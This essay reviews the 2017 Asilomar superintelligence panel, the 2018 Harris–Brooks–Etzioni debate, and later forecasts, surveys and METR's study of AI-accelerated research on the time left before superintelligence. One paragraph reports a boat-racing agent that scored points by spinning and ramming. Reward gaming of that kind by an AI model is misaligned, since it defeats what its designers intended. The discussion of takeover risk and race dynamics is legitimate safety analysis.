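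Scott Alexander, writing on Slate Star Codex, was more interested in the conference than in the panel, and called it partly a "coming-out party" for AI safety research. In one of the most popular talks, about breaking the taboo on the subject, the speaker mentioned a young researcher who had hidden his interest in safety from his professor, then found out that the professor was hiding the same interest. Alexander thought the organisers had been clever to put an afternoon on superintelligence between sessions on job losses and biased algorithms, because sceptics could attend without seeming to endorse it. Everyone then saw prestigious people applaud safety research, which he thought created a general belief that everyone agreed it was valuable, "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". Alexander doesn't discuss Harris either, but his doubt is a reason not to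 read too much into nine panellists saying yes.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, enjoyed what he called the "super-panel". When Conn (2017) asked him about the highlights in *Patrick Lin Interview*, he picked out Kurzweil's remark that perfectly safe AI would not be enough. Later in the interview, he credited Harris with the same idea, recalling that Harris had asked what would follow "even if God dropped down perfect AI to us today" and had answered that people could still abuse it. Lin was speaking from memory three months afterwards, but the remark fits the warning about trillionaires in Harris's TED talk. Of these three, only Lin responded to something Harris had said, and it wasn't the argument about distant dates.

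### The press

Most press coverage of the panel focused on Musk. Marketing AI Institute put him first in its headline, followed by Bostrom and Hassabis. Nature World News (2017) named the same three men, left Harris out, and credited the video to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute instead of the Future of Life Institute. Big Think also gave Musk the most space, but it quoted Harris at some length.

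Big Think also makes one of the two common errors about the panel. It reports that most panelists expected superintelligence, that it was "just a matter of when", and that the predictions "ranged from days to years", which a reader would naturally count from January 2017. But Musk's prediction of days was about the takeoff. He said that if a machine became as smart as the smartest and most inventive human, it might need only days to become "smarter than the sum of humanity". Marketing AI Institute also reports the question as being about the takeoff.

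The other error is in the Trustless Computing Association's account, which says all the panelists agreed that superintelligence "may be just years or a decade away". None of the quotations it prints supports this. The panelists agreed that superintelligence was possible but disagreed about the length of the takeoff. These mistakes matter for Harris in particular because he was answering people who thought superintelligence was 50 or 100 years off. He would have had little reason to do so if everyone around him had just agreed that it might be a decade away.

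By November, the panel was being cited as evidence. The Next Web's *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will cure disease if it doesn’t kill us* (2017) opened with the panel's unanimous "yes" and concluded that there no longer seemed to be a debate about whether computers would become more intelligent than people, "only when". This treated a possibility as a certainty and the agreement of nine invited speakers as universal. The question was still being debated, and Harris would soon take part in a bad-tempered debate about it.

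### Palm Springs, March 2018

In March 2018, Harris debated the dangers of AI with Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, at an exclusive conference hosted by Amazon and its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, in Palm Springs, California. The New York Times obtained a recording, and Metz described the debate that June.

Harris warned that the world was in an AI arms race, so researchers might not have enough time to make superintelligence safe. Brooks replied, "This is something you have made up." He implied that Harris's reasoning was unscientific because nobody could prove it right or wrong. Harris answered that this criticism didn't make sense.

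The moderator eventually stopped them and asked for questions from the audience. Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute said that he was "not going to grandstand". Then, with Brooks urging him on, he walked onto the stage and criticised Harris for three minutes. He said AI systems were so limited that it made no sense to spend so much time worrying about superintelligence. He said the people who shared Musk's fears were philosophers, social scientists and writers, not AI researchers. Among AI scientists, he said, the idea that people should start worrying was "very much a fringe argument".

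Metz doesn't report a reply from Harris to Etzioni. Brooks and Etzioni had made three complaints: that nobody could test Harris's claim, that it was too early to worry, and that the worriers were outsiders.

### Could anyone test the claim?

Brooks's criticism was reasonable, because Harris said only that researchers might run out of time, and nothing that happens before superintelligence exists could prove that wrong. Brooks had held himself to a stricter standard. On 1 January 2018 he published a table of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and space travel, and promised to check them every year until 2050.

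Harris answered with a joke. A better reply would have been that the claim that researchers will have enough time is no easier to test than the claim that they might not. If the warning fails Brooks's standard, so does the reassurance, and people still have to decide how much safety work to do.

According to Alexander, political scientists and lawyers at Asilomar were already working on the kind of race Harris described. The attendees, mostly Americans and Europeans, also realised that they had few contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers who could help prevent it.

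Forecasts of AGI are hard to test because experts can't have a track record on an event that has never happened, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, points out. Experts' answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. The median date moved by more than 69 years when researchers asked about the automation of labour instead of a machine that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person.

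Narrower questions can be answered. In a 2025 survey cited in the review, a quarter of the experts thought AI had an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter put the chance at only 30%. Williams reported that Alpöge and Claude proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

### Was it too early to worry?

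Etzioni was right about the AI of 2018, which could beat anyone at Go but do almost nothing else. But limited systems could already go wrong in the way that worried Harris. Metz gives the example of a program that OpenAI trained to score as many points as possible in a boat-racing video game. It learned to collect points by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats. Its designers had rewarded something other than what they wanted, and researchers could study that problem without waiting for a smarter machine.

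Hassabis told Metz that Musk's views were extreme and so were those of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who had called Musk's warnings irresponsible. Hassabis thought things would get serious "in the decades to come" and, like Harris, concluded that "we need to use the downtime, when things are calm, to prepare."

Lin raised a limit to this reasoning in his interview about the Asilomar principles. If a disaster is bad enough, multiplying its size by even a tiny probability gives a large number. Lin's example was a probability of 0.000001%, which works out at 80 expected deaths for a disaster that would kill all eight billion people on Earth. Somebody could use the same calculation to demand money for any danger they could imagine, so it matters whether the risk is remote or merely uncertain.

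Experts don't treat it as that remote. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI experts estimated in May and June how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median answers depended on how fast AI improves between now and 2030:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
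| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even the 2% is two million times Lin's figure. These are opinions about something that has never happened, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. In explaining their estimates, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt, which is close to what Harris told Brooks.

Tegmark, who had moderated the panel, said in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) that people had "kind of stopped saying" superintelligence would take 50 or 100 years. He campaigns on the issue, so he isn't a neutral witness. Brooks, however, has hardly changed his view. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he still expects no robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, and none with any real idea of its own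 existence before 2050.

Brooks's record of predictions about robots is good. In mid-2026 he could point out that nobody had shown a robot that reliably helped an old person out of bed. But a machine could presumably be dangerous without such physical skills, and his table has no entry for proving theorems or doing AI research, the areas where machines have advanced fastest. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he notes that he correctly predicted a "next big thing" in AI no earlier than 2023, and admits he had no idea that it would be language models.

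The best recent evidence on whether time is short comes from METR. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small METR team studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team looked at the performance of released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, a baseline period given by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The team was confident that growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

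The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include models from other companies. If superintelligence were 10 years away at the old pace, it would be five years away at twice that pace, about seven at 1.4 times, about nine at 1.1 times, and about three and a half at 2.9 times. Most of the tasks also had clear right answers, so messier work may not have sped up as much.

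Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic may have been guarding its lead or trying not to make a race worse. Either way, it was taking its rivals' speed into account, so the race Harris described was not imaginary by then.

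METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that if the acceleration compounded, with better models speeding up the research that produces the next ones, a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and hadn't seen the removed evidence.

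An extrapolation can give such a short time if the pace of progress keeps doubling. Suppose it doubles whenever the company completes what used to be a year of progress. The next such "year" takes six months, the one after that takes three months, then six weeks, and so on, so any number of them fit into twelve months. The pace can't actually keep doubling forever, because at some point researchers will run short of chips or electricity, or will have to wait for experiments to finish. METR's data can't settle whether they will reach these limits before or after superintelligence.

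In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Etzioni's reason for not worrying, that AI was too limited, no longer holds. Eight years is also a short time if the safety work is as hard as Harris feared.

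### Was it a fringe view?

Etzioni's description of the worriers fitted Harris, who had never worked in AI, but not his fellow panelists Russell, Selman and Hassabis, who had spent their careers in the field. It also wasn't unusual for experts to expect superintelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of four groups of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050 and expected superintelligence less than 30 years after that. However, Bostrom had a stake in the subject, and respondents who expected superintelligence weren't necessarily worried about it.

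In 2023, researchers asked AI specialists how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers. Half of the respondents said 5% or less, but some gave very high numbers, which raised the mean. Also in 2023, many prominent AI scientists signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

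In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) say they think that asking for probabilities of extinction gives a distorted view of researchers' concerns. They instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use, misuse, misinformation and jobs were all named more often. This is the best support Etzioni's view has had, though the answers date from the summer of 2024 and only about 5% of the people invited completed the survey.

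The two results are compatible, because someone can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. So Etzioni was probably right that few AI researchers considered superintelligence their top concern, but wrong if he meant that hardly any took the danger seriously.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about a catastrophe. Reading more about safety might make them worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about it, so the survey can't show that reading changed anyone's mind.

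Even if everyone worried about AI had been an outsider, that wouldn't have made Harris's argument wrong. Expertise matters more for the technical judgements the argument relies on, such as how fast AI will improve, but insiders have made some of these judgements poorly. Metz recalls that top researchers had expected a machine that could master Go to take another decade. Two weeks before DeepMind revealed it had one, Yann LeCun said such a machine was unlikely to exist.
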